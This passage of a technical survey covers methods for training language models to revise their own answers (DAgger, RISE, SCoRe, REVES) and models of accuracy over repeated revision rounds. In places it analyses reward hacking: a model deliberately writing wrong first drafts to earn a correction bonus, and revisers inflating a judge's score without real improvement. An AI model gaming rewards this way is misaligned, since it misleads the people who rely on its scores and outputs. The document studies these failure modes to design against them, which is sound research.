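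In one respect, exposure bias may be a worse problem for revisers than for generators. He et al. note that teacher forcing is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between real text and the model's own output. As training succeeds, the output that a generator must continue therefore becomes more like the text it trained on. Preference training, by contrast, is supposed to make the model's first answers better than the stored drafts, so the more it succeeds, the less the reviser's own drafts may resemble those it learned to improve.

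## Training experiments that use the model's own drafts

If a model revises its own drafts badly because it was never trained on them, the obvious remedy is to train it on them. Several groups have tried this since 2024, and the resulting models usually gain more from revision than models trained only on stored text. But a model trained entirely on its own drafts can still learn to leave them all unchanged. The training also needs a way to supply or recognise better revisions.

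### DAgger as a loop for revision

DAgger translates into a simple procedure for revisers:

1. Have the current model answer each training question and revise its answer as many times as it would in use. Save every draft.
2. Obtain a better revision of each saved draft.
3. Add the question, draft and better revision to the dataset, keeping everything collected earlier.
4. Retrain the reviser on the whole dataset.
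5. Repeat from step 1 with the new model, whose drafts now contain different mistakes.

Suppose the model makes the division mistake on the remainder question, while the stored drafts contain only addition mistakes. The first pass through the loop adds the division mistake to the data, along with a revision containing the correct working, 192 = 7 × 27 + 3. Once the model stops making that mistake, later passes add whatever mistakes it makes instead. DAgger's error bound depends on how well the learner does in the situations it reaches by itself, and the loop trains the model on those situations.

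The better revision in step 2 can come from several places:

- A stronger model or a person can write it. This works even when the model can't fix the draft itself, but the model may be unable to reproduce what the teacher writes.
- The model can write N revisions, and a checker can pick the best. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of fixing the draft, 16 attempts produce at least one right answer 81% of the time. In practice the attempts often share mistakes, so the true figure is lower.
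- A checker can score the model's revisions without providing any target text, as in reinforcement learning.
- A person can compare two revisions, or a revision with its draft. No answer key is necessary, but the winner may still be poor.

### RISE

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, built a version of this loop called RISE and tested it on maths. The model answers a question and tries again several times, with its earlier attempts in the prompt. In the distillation variant, a more capable model supplies a better answer at each step. In the self-distillation variant, the model writes 16 candidates itself and an answer checker picks the best. Training gives more weight to answers that score above the average for their question. For each new round of training, Qu and colleagues start again from the original model and train on all the data collected so far, as DAgger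 does.

They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on chains of attempts written by a more capable model, because otherwise it often failed to follow the instructions for revising. The model therefore learned from another model's attempts before it learned from its own, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The table shows the distillation variant's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The last column shows accuracy when the final answer is chosen by majority vote over a chain of five answers, the first and four revisions.

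| Model and training | First answer | Vote over five independent answers | Vote over a chain of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 10.5% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama 2, another model's chains | 32.9% | 45.4% | 39.2% |
| Llama 2, plus one iteration on its own attempts | 35.6% | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| Llama 2, plus two iterations | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B, one iteration | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |

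After Llama 2 was trained on another model's chains of attempts, answering in a chain raised its accuracy by 6.3 points. After two iterations of training on its own chains, the gain was 17.7 points. Much of that gain comes from voting. After two iterations, the chain beat five independent answers, which use the same number of samples, by only 4 points. On the harder MATH problems, the two methods tied at 10.4%. With Mistral, the chain led by 8.6 points on GSM8K and 8.9 on MATH.

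The teacher's answers alone don't explain the improvement. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the teacher's correct answers without earlier attempts in the prompt, its accuracy rose by 6.6 points, from 27.4% on the first answer to 34.0% after the chain. By contrast, a single iteration of RISE raised it by 15.1 points.

In the same paper, models trained on improvements to their own attempts did better after one iteration on GSM8K than models trained on expert data alone. This supports the covariate-shift explanation, but the paper presents the results only as a chart, and the comparison used one dataset and one iteration.

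Self-distillation was much less successful at teaching revision. One iteration raised Llama 3 8B's first-answer accuracy from 45.3% to 65.6%, but its gain from the chain rose only from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Mistral's gain fell from 5.3 points to 2.7. (The paper prints 6.6, which doesn't match its columns.) For both models, voting over five independent answers worked better than the chain, at 80.7% against 73.8% for Llama 3 and 44.4% against 39.5% for Mistral. Qu and colleagues expect more iterations to help but lacked the computing power to run them.

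### How a model learns not to revise

Reinforcement learning removes the need for target revisions and can use fresh drafts at every training step. Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest version, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a maths question, revised its answer, and was rewarded if the second answer was right. Both answers improved during training, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases, which is called behaviour collapse.

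Collapse happens because two strategies can earn the same reward on the training questions. The model can learn to correct mistakes, or it can learn to get the first answer right and repeat it, which is close to what ordinary training already teaches. Collapse also sustains itself, because a model that rarely changes an answer rarely produces a successful correction to learn from.

Covariate shift can't be responsible here, since the model trained on its own current drafts throughout. Kumar and colleagues say that on-policy data can fix the shift but not the collapse. Pair-SFT showed signs of both problems, so fresh drafts alone might not have prevented its failure.

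### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe, whose results on code appeared earlier, to prevent collapse. Stage I rewards only the second answer and adds a strong KL penalty that keeps the *first* answers close to those of the original model:

maximise E[ r(y₂) − β₂ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and y₂ is the second answer. Training also applies a weaker KL penalty to both answers. Improving the first answer doesn't increase the reward, so the model has to improve the revision. The first answers stay worse than they could be, which leaves many mistakes for the model to learn to correct.

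Stage II rewards both answers and adds a progress bonus to the second, equal to α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. With α = 10, the value in the experiments, the second answer's total reward is as follows:

| First answer | Second answer | Ordinary reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
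| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 |

The bonus doesn't change which revisions are worth making, because the break-even point between fixing wrong drafts and breaking right ones stays the same. Whether the draft is right or wrong, a right revision gets 11 more reward than a wrong one with the bonus, and 1 more without it. The bonus therefore makes the second answer matter 11 times as much relative to the first answer and the KL penalties.

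A bonus like this could also teach a model to write a wrong first answer on purpose and then correct it, which would earn 11 in total, compared with 2 for two right answers. Kumar and colleagues avoid this incentive by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so the bonus never counts toward the first answer.

On 500 MATH problems, SCoRe's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. It fixed 29 of its 200 wrong answers (14.5%) and broke 7 of its 300 right ones (2.3%), while the original model fixed 10% and broke 30%. Most of the improvement in revision therefore came from breaking fewer right answers, as it did for Pair-SFT, but SCoRe also fixed a larger share of its wrong ones.

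Kumar and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version | First answer | Second answer | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Trained on first answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

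The second row shows that getting better at maths doesn't automatically make a model better at revising. It also gives a more demanding baseline for SCoRe. The model trained only on first answers gets 61.8% of them right, and SCoRe's second answer is 2.6 points more accurate but takes about twice the computation. The other rows suggest that each component helps, but the differences in revision gain are only 9 to 11 problems and could partly be chance.

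None of these versions compares stored drafts with fresh ones while keeping everything else the same. The STaR version comes closest because it trains the model to imitate successful revisions collected in batches, but it also changes how the model learns from them.

In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues supplemented the model's fresh drafts with first answers sampled from the original model. They say this can bring substantial benefits when training data are limited, especially in Stage II, when the model's own drafts may have come to differ from the original ones, but they give no figures. The model still wrote new revisions of the stored drafts and received rewards for them, rather than imitating stored corrections. The extra drafts may have helped simply by giving it more kinds of mistake to practise on.

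### REVES and the chance of recovery

*REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of reinforcement learning over several rounds of revision. If a model gives two wrong answers and then a right one, the usual method rewards all three equally because the last one was right. These errors in credit average out over many chains of answers, but the signal for any single revision is weak.

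Their method assumes that a checker stops the chain at the first right answer. The chance of success within K attempts is then

P(success) = Σ P(attempt t is needed) × P(attempt t is right, given that it is needed), for t = 1 to K.

Suppose the first answer is right 40% of the time, the first revision fixes 25% of the wrong drafts, and the second fixes 20% of those still wrong. The total success rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.64. Liu and colleagues call the chance of fixing a particular draft in one attempt its one-step recovery probability. Since total success is a weighted sum of these probabilities, each draft can become a separate training question, without dividing credit among the steps in a chain of revisions.

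However, the weights depend on the model. A change that fixes more drafts in the first round may leave errors that are harder to fix in the second. Training on each draft separately ignores this effect, so the model needs new drafts as it changes.

At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), REVES has the current model answer every question and revise its answers, with up to eight attempts per question. It keeps the chains of attempts that started wrong and ended right, and turns their intermediate answers into prompts to revise the answer and prompts to judge whether it is correct. The model then trains on these prompts and the original questions, using ordinary reinforcement learning on single responses. The drafts are a little out of date by the end of an epoch, so the training is on-policy for the revisions but only approximately on-policy for the drafts.

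Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model could run its program on the public tests, see what failed and try again, with up to 32 attempts in all.

| Training | First program right | Right after up to 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Standard multi-turn reinforcement learning | 19.4% | 25.5% |
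| REVES | 18.9% | 29.5% |

REVES leads by 6.5 and 4.0 points, although its first programs are no better. With four attempts, it leads by 3.0 and 2.5 points. For the newer Qwen3-4B, REVES beats the standard multi-turn method by 1.4 points with 32 attempts.

These leads don't measure the benefit of training on a model's own drafts, because the multi-turn model also trained on its own drafts and the single-answer model never trained on revision. They also don't prove that the model makes good use of what it reads. When a checker ends the chain at the first correct answer, a model can succeed more often just by trying a different answer each time. On questions with four options, a random guesser and a model that repeats its first guess are both right 25% of the time on the first attempt. After two attempts, the random guesser has succeeded 44% of the time and the repeating model still 25%.

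After training on single answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 27.8% of the problems when it wrote separate programs and a scorer chose among them, but 23.0% when it revised. After REVES training, it solved 29.3% with separate programs and 29.5% with revision. REVES removed the disadvantage of having a wrong draft in the prompt, but didn't make revision clearly better than starting over.

The checker matters even more in maths. On MATH, the REVES model's first answers were right 76.8% of the time. With up to four attempts and a perfect checker to stop it, accuracy rose to 85.6%. When the model instead used its own confidence to decide when to stop, accuracy fell slightly to 76.2%. A stricter confidence threshold and up to 16 attempts raised it to 81.6%. The model had learned to repair many of its mistakes, but it was much less reliable at identifying which answers needed repair.

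### Do the drafts need to be fresh?

Liu and colleagues directly tested whether refreshing the drafts during training helps. In one version the model generated drafts only before the first epoch, and in the other it generated new ones every epoch. The second version did better on both AIME 2024 and MATH, by what Liu and colleagues describe as a substantial margin. They argue that old drafts stop being useful once the model no longer makes the mistakes in them.

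This comparison tests the effect of fixed drafts more directly than most experiments do, because both versions use the same model, questions and kind of training. But REVES adds the new drafts to the old ones, so the refreshed version also has more drafts, and more varied ones. A fairer test would give the other version the same number of extra drafts, generated by the original model.

By contrast, *DRIFT* (2026) reports matching or exceeding multi-turn reinforcement learning on maths and general reasoning using one batch of chains, sampled from the original model and never refreshed. The method fine-tunes on each chain's last answer with a weight proportional to exp(R/β), where R is higher for chains that reach a right answer sooner. With β = 0.5, for example, a chain with R = 1 would count about seven times as much as one with R = 0.

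In theory, if a KL penalty keeps the trained model near the original, weighting the original model's chains in this way gives the ideal distribution over chains. One large batch from the original model is therefore enough in principle, but a finite batch will contain few examples of mistakes that the original model rarely makes, however high their weight. Keeping only the last answer is also an approximation to the theory, made to avoid rewarding the wrong answers earlier in the chain.

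Two features of the set-up probably help. The stored drafts come from the same model before training, so at first they differ little from the drafts it would write itself. The model is also told that its answer was wrong before each new attempt, so it never has to decide whether to keep a correct one. *Self-Distillation Zero*, where fixed drafts also worked well, shares both features. Fresh drafts may matter most when training changes the model a lot or when the stored drafts come from a different source.

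### Software agents as a parallel case

Agents that repair software face the same problem over many more steps. An agent reads files, edits code and runs tests, and each action changes what it sees next. A small model trained on a stronger model's successful runs may open the wrong file early and reach a situation that never occurred in those runs.

Li and colleagues applied DAgger to this case, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher and two Qwen3 models as the students. The teacher took some of the turns, chosen at random, and took fewer as training proceeded. The table gives the share of real software issues the students resolved, out of 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

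| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's runs | On-policy distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every action itself and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to its words. This method did worse than DAgger, which suggests that a shortage of student-made situations is not the only problem. An untrained student often makes no progress, so the teacher ends up scoring hopeless runs, whereas DAgger's mixture showed the student successful work from the start. The two methods also use different losses, which may account for part of the difference in results.

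Li and colleagues also measured the shift itself, by letting the 4-billion-parameter student run on its own and calculating how far its predictions were from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With fine-tuning on the teacher's runs, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training on those runs continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, switch from the student model to an expert only once per run. The student starts the task, and the expert takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and finishes it. The researchers keep the run if the final program passes its tests. This "on-policy expert correction" lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, but the student trains on a complete recovery instead of a single good action.

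A 32-billion-parameter student resolved 31.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks before this training. Training on 961 corrections and 961 ordinary expert runs raised the figure to 39.0%, while training on 3,000 expert runs without corrections raised it to 36.0%. The best result, 40.0%, came from 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs. In early experiments, a mixture also worked better than either kind of data alone.

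The student should learn from the expert's turns in these runs but not from its own. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger student on both, it resolved only 31.8% of tasks, almost the same as before training. For a 7-billion-parameter student, including the student's own turns made no difference. When training a model to revise, the flawed draft should likewise go in the prompt, and the loss should apply only to the text that improves it, because otherwise the model is also trained to write the flawed draft.

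### When the teacher can't cope with the student's drafts

DAgger assumes an expert who gives good advice in any situation. A language model used as a teacher may not give such advice, because of contextual drag. If it reads a weak student's muddled draft, its revision could be worse than the answer it would have written from scratch.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this a two-sided shift. Histories written by the student resemble those it will face in use, but the teacher may be unreliable on them. The teacher is more reliable on histories it wrote itself, but these are less like the ones the student will face. The paper's bound on the resulting error has a term for each problem, so using only the student's histories reduces the term for mismatched histories but may increase the term for teacher unreliability.

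Liao and colleagues' method, ReOPD, reuses the teacher's recorded runs. It cuts a run off at some step, has the student write the next action, and trains the student towards the teacher's probabilities for that action. It picks early steps more often because the two models' histories have diverged less by then. Liao and colleagues report that ReOPD improves on fully on-policy distillation in maths when the teacher is much stronger than the student, and roughly matches it on search tasks, where the teacher works well on the student's histories.

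ReOPD's result is a counterexample to the idea that a model must train on its own earlier text. But the student writes the action it is trained on, so ReOPD is still far from imitating stored answers. Also, the evidence comes from agents, where the teacher has to continue from whatever has already happened.

For revision, an easier option is to have the teacher answer the question without seeing the draft, but the model then learns to replace drafts instead of repairing them. For a long program or report, a developer might do better to show the teacher the draft, keep only the revisions that a checker accepts, and mix in some stored examples that the teacher handles well.

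### What the methods cost

The cost of using own drafts depends mainly on how often the model has to write new ones.

| Method | When it collects new drafts | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| *DRIFT* | Once, before training | Answer checker |
| RISE | Between iterations, with one or two in the experiments | Teacher, or best of 16 with a checker |
| REVES | Every epoch | Checker |
| SCoRe | Throughout training | Answer checker |
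| DAgger for agents | Every iteration | Teacher's action at every turn |

SCoRe's MATH run had 3,000 training steps with a batch size of 512, or about 1.5 million examples, each requiring a draft and then a revision. REVES avoids most of this sequential work. On eight Nvidia H200 processors, three iterations of REVES took about 30 hours, including 9 to generate drafts, while standard multi-turn training took more than 48 hours. Training agents also requires running real tools. Liao and colleagues' replay method needs no tool calls while the student trains, and each run is at least four times as fast as on-policy distillation.

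A developer can also keep the drafts from going out of date by training one network to revise the first drafts of another that stays unchanged, as PIT did. Drafts collected at the start then remain representative of what the reviser will receive in the first round. Later rounds would still need new drafts, because the reviser's own output becomes the draft. The developer would also have to run two networks and give up improving the one that writes first drafts.

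### A version for human preferences

All the main results above depend on an answer key, a set of tests or a teacher. Liu and colleagues say that REVES doesn't directly extend to preference learning, because it needs a reliable checker during training. Summaries and advice have no such checker, but people can still compare a revision with its draft.

SRPO could train its reviser on the current model's own drafts without changing its loss formula. Before each new iteration, the model would write a draft and revise it, a judge would compare the two versions, and the pair would be added to the dataset. These pairs would also supply the light edits that SRPO's stored pairs lack. ARIES uses a similar loop, with a reward model as the judge.

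Preference labels already contain something like SCoRe's progress bonus, because the judge compares the revision with the draft. A copy counts as a tie, a repair as a win and damage as a loss. This gives the model a reason to revise, but it may still collapse into copying its draft if it can't find improvements that the judge reliably notices. As a precaution, a developer could borrow SCoRe's Stage I, which holds the first drafts steady while the model learns to revise. The dataset should also include drafts that are already good, with some revisions that make them worse, so that the model learns when to stop revising.

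The number of labels seems manageable if the model collects drafts in batches. REVES trained on 8,313 questions, so one comparison per question in each of three iterations would require about 25,000 labels, roughly a quarter as many as in SRPO's summarisation dataset. SCoRe's 1.5 million examples would be far too many for people to judge, so a method that needs fresh labels at every step would have to use a learned judge. That judge would need regular checks against people's choices on the model's latest revisions.

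## What happens to answers over many rounds of revision

When a model keeps revising, accuracy usually changes most in the first round or two and then levels off, either above the accuracy of the first drafts or well below it. A simple formula predicts which from the fix rate and the break rate, but only if those rates stay the same from round to round, and several experiments suggest that they often don't.

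### A model with two states

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and that the fix rate p and the break rate q stay the same in every round. If accuracy is a before a round, then

accuracy after the round = (1 − q)a + p(1 − a).

Accuracy stops changing when fixes and breaks balance, which happens at

L = p/(p + q).

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and L by 1 − p − q. If accuracy starts at a₀, it is therefore L + (1 − p − q)ᵗ(a₀ − L) after t rounds. The limit L is also the break-even accuracy for a single revision, so revision helps a model that starts below L and hurts one that starts above it.

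The table applies the formula to Kumar and colleagues' results on MATH. They measured only the first round, and the later columns assume the rates stay the same.

| Model | Fix rate | Break rate | First answers | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.7% | 30.0% | 52.6% | 41.4% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 24% |
| Pair-SFT | 11.3% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 55.7% | 58.7% | 62% |
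| SCoRe | 14.5% | 2.3% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 75.7% | 86% |

The break rate, the share of correct answers that a revision makes wrong, matters most here. The share of wrong answers that SCoRe fixes is only about one and a half times the base model's, but the accuracy it approaches over many rounds is more than three times as high.

Revisers that gain equally in one round can also reach very different accuracies over many rounds. Revisers A, B and C in the earlier made-up example all raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. If they kept fixing and breaking answers at the same rates, A would level off at 75%, B would slowly approach 100% because it never breaks a right answer, and C would slip back to 65% because it breaks so many.

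### Why the rates change

The limits in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts, because SCoRe trained for only one round of revision, and the errors that remain after a round are probably harder to fix than the ones it corrected.

Suppose half of SCoRe's 200 wrong answers are to questions it can never get right, and it fixes 29% of the others. The first round would still match the experiment, with 29 fixes, 7 breaks and 64.4% accuracy, but accuracy would eventually level off at 74% instead of 86%. Similarly, if half of the base model's right answers always survived revision, its accuracy would level off at 37% instead of 24%. In both cases, projecting from the first round overstates how far accuracy will eventually move.

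*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives some evidence that how much a model gains from repeated revision depends on the type of error it makes. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving until the third round, when their correction rates reached 68% and 61%, while DeepSeek stalled at 20% after the first. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that a model can often fix a slip by checking its work, but that a wrong approach is much harder to fix.

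The rate at which revision breaks correct answers can also change from round to round. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models correctly judged 60–80% of their answers. Over successive rounds, they flagged more of their wrong answers but also failed to preserve right ones, and revision ended up breaking more answers than it fixed.

If the rates are constant and p + q is below 1, accuracy can only keep rising or keep falling. A curve that peaks and then declines, like SRPO's on Arena-Hard, therefore shows that the overall rates changed, but not why.

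### How well the formula fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. In their plots, the predicted and measured curves lie close together. For Llama 3 8B, both rates stayed nearly constant. When they gave this model sets of starting answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, its accuracy always converged to the same value.

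This is a real test because the predictions came before the later rounds, but the conditions favoured the formula. The prompt contained only the latest answer, so earlier mistakes could affect a new answer only through that one. In half of the datasets, the answers were fixed choices such as yes or no, so the draft was just a label and couldn't pass on a flawed chain of reasoning. Yang and colleagues leave tests on multi-step reasoning to future work.

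Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, compared predicted limits with measured accuracy on five maths benchmarks. The average error was 2.88%, and on three benchmarks it was at most 0.1%. However, they describe calculating the limit from the fixes and breaks observed as answers to the same dataset were repeatedly revised. Once accuracy has levelled off, fixes and breaks are equal in number, so the predicted limit, p/(p + q), has to match accuracy whatever caused the plateau. Some of the agreement may therefore come from how the limit is calculated.

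Their accuracy figures are more informative because they cover up to 64 rounds. The table compares repeated revision with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | 8 rounds | 64 rounds | Vote over 8 | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 75.2% | 85.4% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 71.1% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
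| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 87.0% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 94.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 94.8% | 95.3% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% |

Increasing the number of revision rounds from 8 to 64 never changed accuracy by more than 3 points. In five of the six rows, voting did better with the same number of answers. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar plateau over five rounds: accuracy rarely rose after the first or second round and often fluctuated slightly. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found almost no new information in answers after the first revision.

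Reitich tested whether rates measured at separate steps can be combined to predict final accuracy. Mistral answered a problem, then answered it again after reading Llama 3.2's solution. Qwen 2.5 then checked and corrected the result. Reitich measured the rates for each step on two sets of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. With one pair of rates per step, the prediction was 12 points too high for systems of equations and 11 points too high for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut these errors to 2 and 6 points. The steps used different models, so this isn't self-revision, but it shows that averaging rates across problem types can make predictions inaccurate even over two steps.

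### When the text stops changing

Accuracy can be stable while the answers keep changing. At SCoRe's predicted accuracy limit of 86%, each round would still correct the answers to about 2% of all problems and make the answers to another 2% wrong. A reviser that copies every draft produces stable text but doesn't improve it.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, measured how much a text changes as a model repeatedly revises it. They had GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off, revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each. They prompted it to make the writing clearer and more concise without changing the technical content. After each round, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old version into the new one, as a share of the text's length.

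At temperature 0, which makes the model's output nearly deterministic, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. Wu and colleagues count a text as approximately settled when two consecutive revisions each change less than 2% of it and alter its word count by less than 3%. Every abstract settled by this standard, on average after one or two revisions. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 behaved similarly.

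At the default temperature, where the model chooses its words more randomly, the average edit followed the curve

edit size ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007,

where t is 0 for the first revision. The part of the edit above the 0.7% floor shrinks by about 60% each round. In this setting, 94% of abstracts passed through at least one round unchanged, but only 56% were unchanged in the last. Some texts had therefore started changing again, so one round without an edit doesn't prove that a text has settled for good.

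The evidence that the settled abstracts were better is weaker. No person rated them, but Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts, and preferred the tenth revision every time. Its average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 out of 5 for the originals to 4.2 after one revision and 5.0 after ten. That last increase is surprisingly large given how little the text changed after the first few rounds.

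An abstract also suits this kind of revision because the original authors have already supplied the facts, so the model can settle on wording without having to find a mistake. A model that answers 1 to the remainder question in every round has also settled. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction* (2025) treats settled performance over repeated rounds as desirable, but it is desirable only if the model settles on good answers.

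### Twelve turns without the original task

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, give a much gloomier account. They ran 12-turn conversations with four models on scientific ideas, data-science code and difficult maths, using 50 tasks of each kind. Some follow-up prompts were vague, such as "improve it", while others were specific, such as requests for faster code or more detailed working. They describe the overall pattern as convergence, then drift, then collapse.

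The collapse was clearest in code. On the first turn, Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed the tests up to 90% of the time, but by the fourth, the best models' pass rates had often fallen to nearly zero. Under vague prompts, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. When asked for ideas, Llama 3.1 8B increasingly repeated itself. By the last turn, less than 8.4% of its phrases were new, even though its answers could be 16 times as long as at the start.

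From the second turn on, the prompt contained only the previous output and an instruction to improve it, so the model no longer saw the task. For example, a program that must store its result under a particular name can fail every test if a rewrite changes that name, and the model has no way to check the requirement. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model repeatedly revises without seeing the task. It is weaker evidence about ordinary revision, where the question stays in the prompt.

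Maths didn't fit the pattern, because accuracy rose over the 12 turns, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama. When the prompt asked for more detail on each step, Llama reached 82%, which is hard to believe for a small model working on olympiad-level problems it could no longer see. A Gemini model marked all 12 answers together, alongside the correct solution, so longer explanations or neighbouring answers may have influenced its verdicts. It would have been safer to use a program that compared only the final answers with the correct ones.

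### Choosing a version and deciding when to stop

A loop can return an answer other than its last. With a perfect checker that stops at the first right answer, the break rate is zero and the formula's limit becomes 100%. Progress can still be slow. At SCoRe's fix rate, accuracy would be 82% after five rounds, compared with 76% without the checker. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, telling models only whether their first answer was right raised accuracy over unaided reflection by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o, with three other models in between.

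Without a checker, a majority vote across rounds can recover a correct answer that a later round made wrong, as it did in experiments with RISE and in those by Snell and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues combined voting with a single revision. Voting over 32 independent attempts per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using the same number of answers for 16 attempts and one revision of each raised it by 10.5 points. For a fixed number of answers, many short chains of revisions may therefore work better than one long one.

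For summaries, a developer might instead ask a model to pick the best version. Reitich's results are a reason to shuffle the versions first. When Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers to each of 200 maths problems, it picked the first one shown 79% of the time. After shuffling, it still picked the first one shown 67.5% of the time, but it picked the originally first answer only 28% of the time, close to chance. A judge that sees a chain of revisions in order could favour the original draft only because it comes first.

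Sometimes it is better not to revise. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested seven models on three datasets and found that revision avoided harm only when the break rate, the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, was below about 0.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed level for o4-mini, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. The threshold is so low because accurate models have many right answers to break and few wrong ones to fix. If 95% of first answers are right and the reviser fixes 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy stays level at a break rate of 0.53%.

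A better prompt can lower the break rate. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it, its break rate fell from 2% to zero, and revision went from lowering accuracy by 6.2 points to raising it by 0.2. The original loss must have built up over several rounds, since a 2% break rate can't lower accuracy by more than 2 points in one round. The new prompt fixed hardly any wrong answers, though. A rule based on the model's stated confidence also stopped harmful revision, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

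Wang and colleagues apply the break-even rule to individual questions. Their system estimates the chance that the first answer is right and skips revision if that chance exceeds L plus a margin for error. Otherwise, it revises until a separate verifier's scores suggest the answer is good enough. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and up to eight rounds, removing both the skipping and stopping rules lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 91.2% on MATH-500 and from 93.9% to 88.4% on GSM8K. Removing only one left accuracy unchanged. Much of the benefit probably comes from the verifier, because using a verifier to pick the best of eight independent answers reached 94.8% on MATH-500 and 92.4% on GSM8K.

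Wu and colleagues propose a rule that uses less computation: stop once consecutive edits fall below a small threshold. This carries little risk when polishing prose, but it does not protect against errors, since a model that confidently repeats a wrong answer will trigger the rule immediately.

Restarting helps when the current answer is less likely to be right than a fresh one. If Kumar and colleagues' base model fell to 27% accuracy after five rounds, starting over would restore it to about 53%. For SCoRe, starting over at the same point would lose a predicted gain of 16 points. Javaji and colleagues recommend stopping or restarting if code isn't right within the first few turns, but didn't test this.

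A milder remedy is to keep the question and drop all but the latest draft. This shortens the prompt and removes old mistakes that might make the next answer worse, but it also removes any correct answer that a later round made wrong. The closest evidence is Song's experiment on planted errors, where a second review did worse with the first still visible than a review in a new session. Developers can save every draft outside the prompt so that a vote or a checker can still choose an earlier one.

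## Whether repeated revision keeps to what people prefer

Accuracy is easy to track over repeated revisions because the answer key stays the same. But most preference training aims at qualities such as clarity or usefulness, which have no answer key. Developers therefore often replace human raters with a judge, either a reward model or a language model with a scoring prompt. Over several rounds, a reviser can keep raising the judge's score while readers see no improvement.

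### How a rising score can mislead

A judge's score is the rating people would give plus an error. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge that adds the same error to every score still ranks answers as people would. When errors differ between answers, the highest-scoring answer is likely to be one that the judge overrates. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, error accounts for half of the winner's lead in score over the average answer. A loop that accepts a revision only when it beats the current score also preserves that error, since a small real improvement may not beat an inflated score.

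Revision can also produce text unlike anything in the judge's training data. Suppose a reviser adds 50 words to an answer each round, at first useful detail and later padding. Suppose also that the judge rates answers as people would, but adds 0.5 for every 50 words beyond the first 100.

| Round | Words | People's rating | Length bonus | Judge's score |
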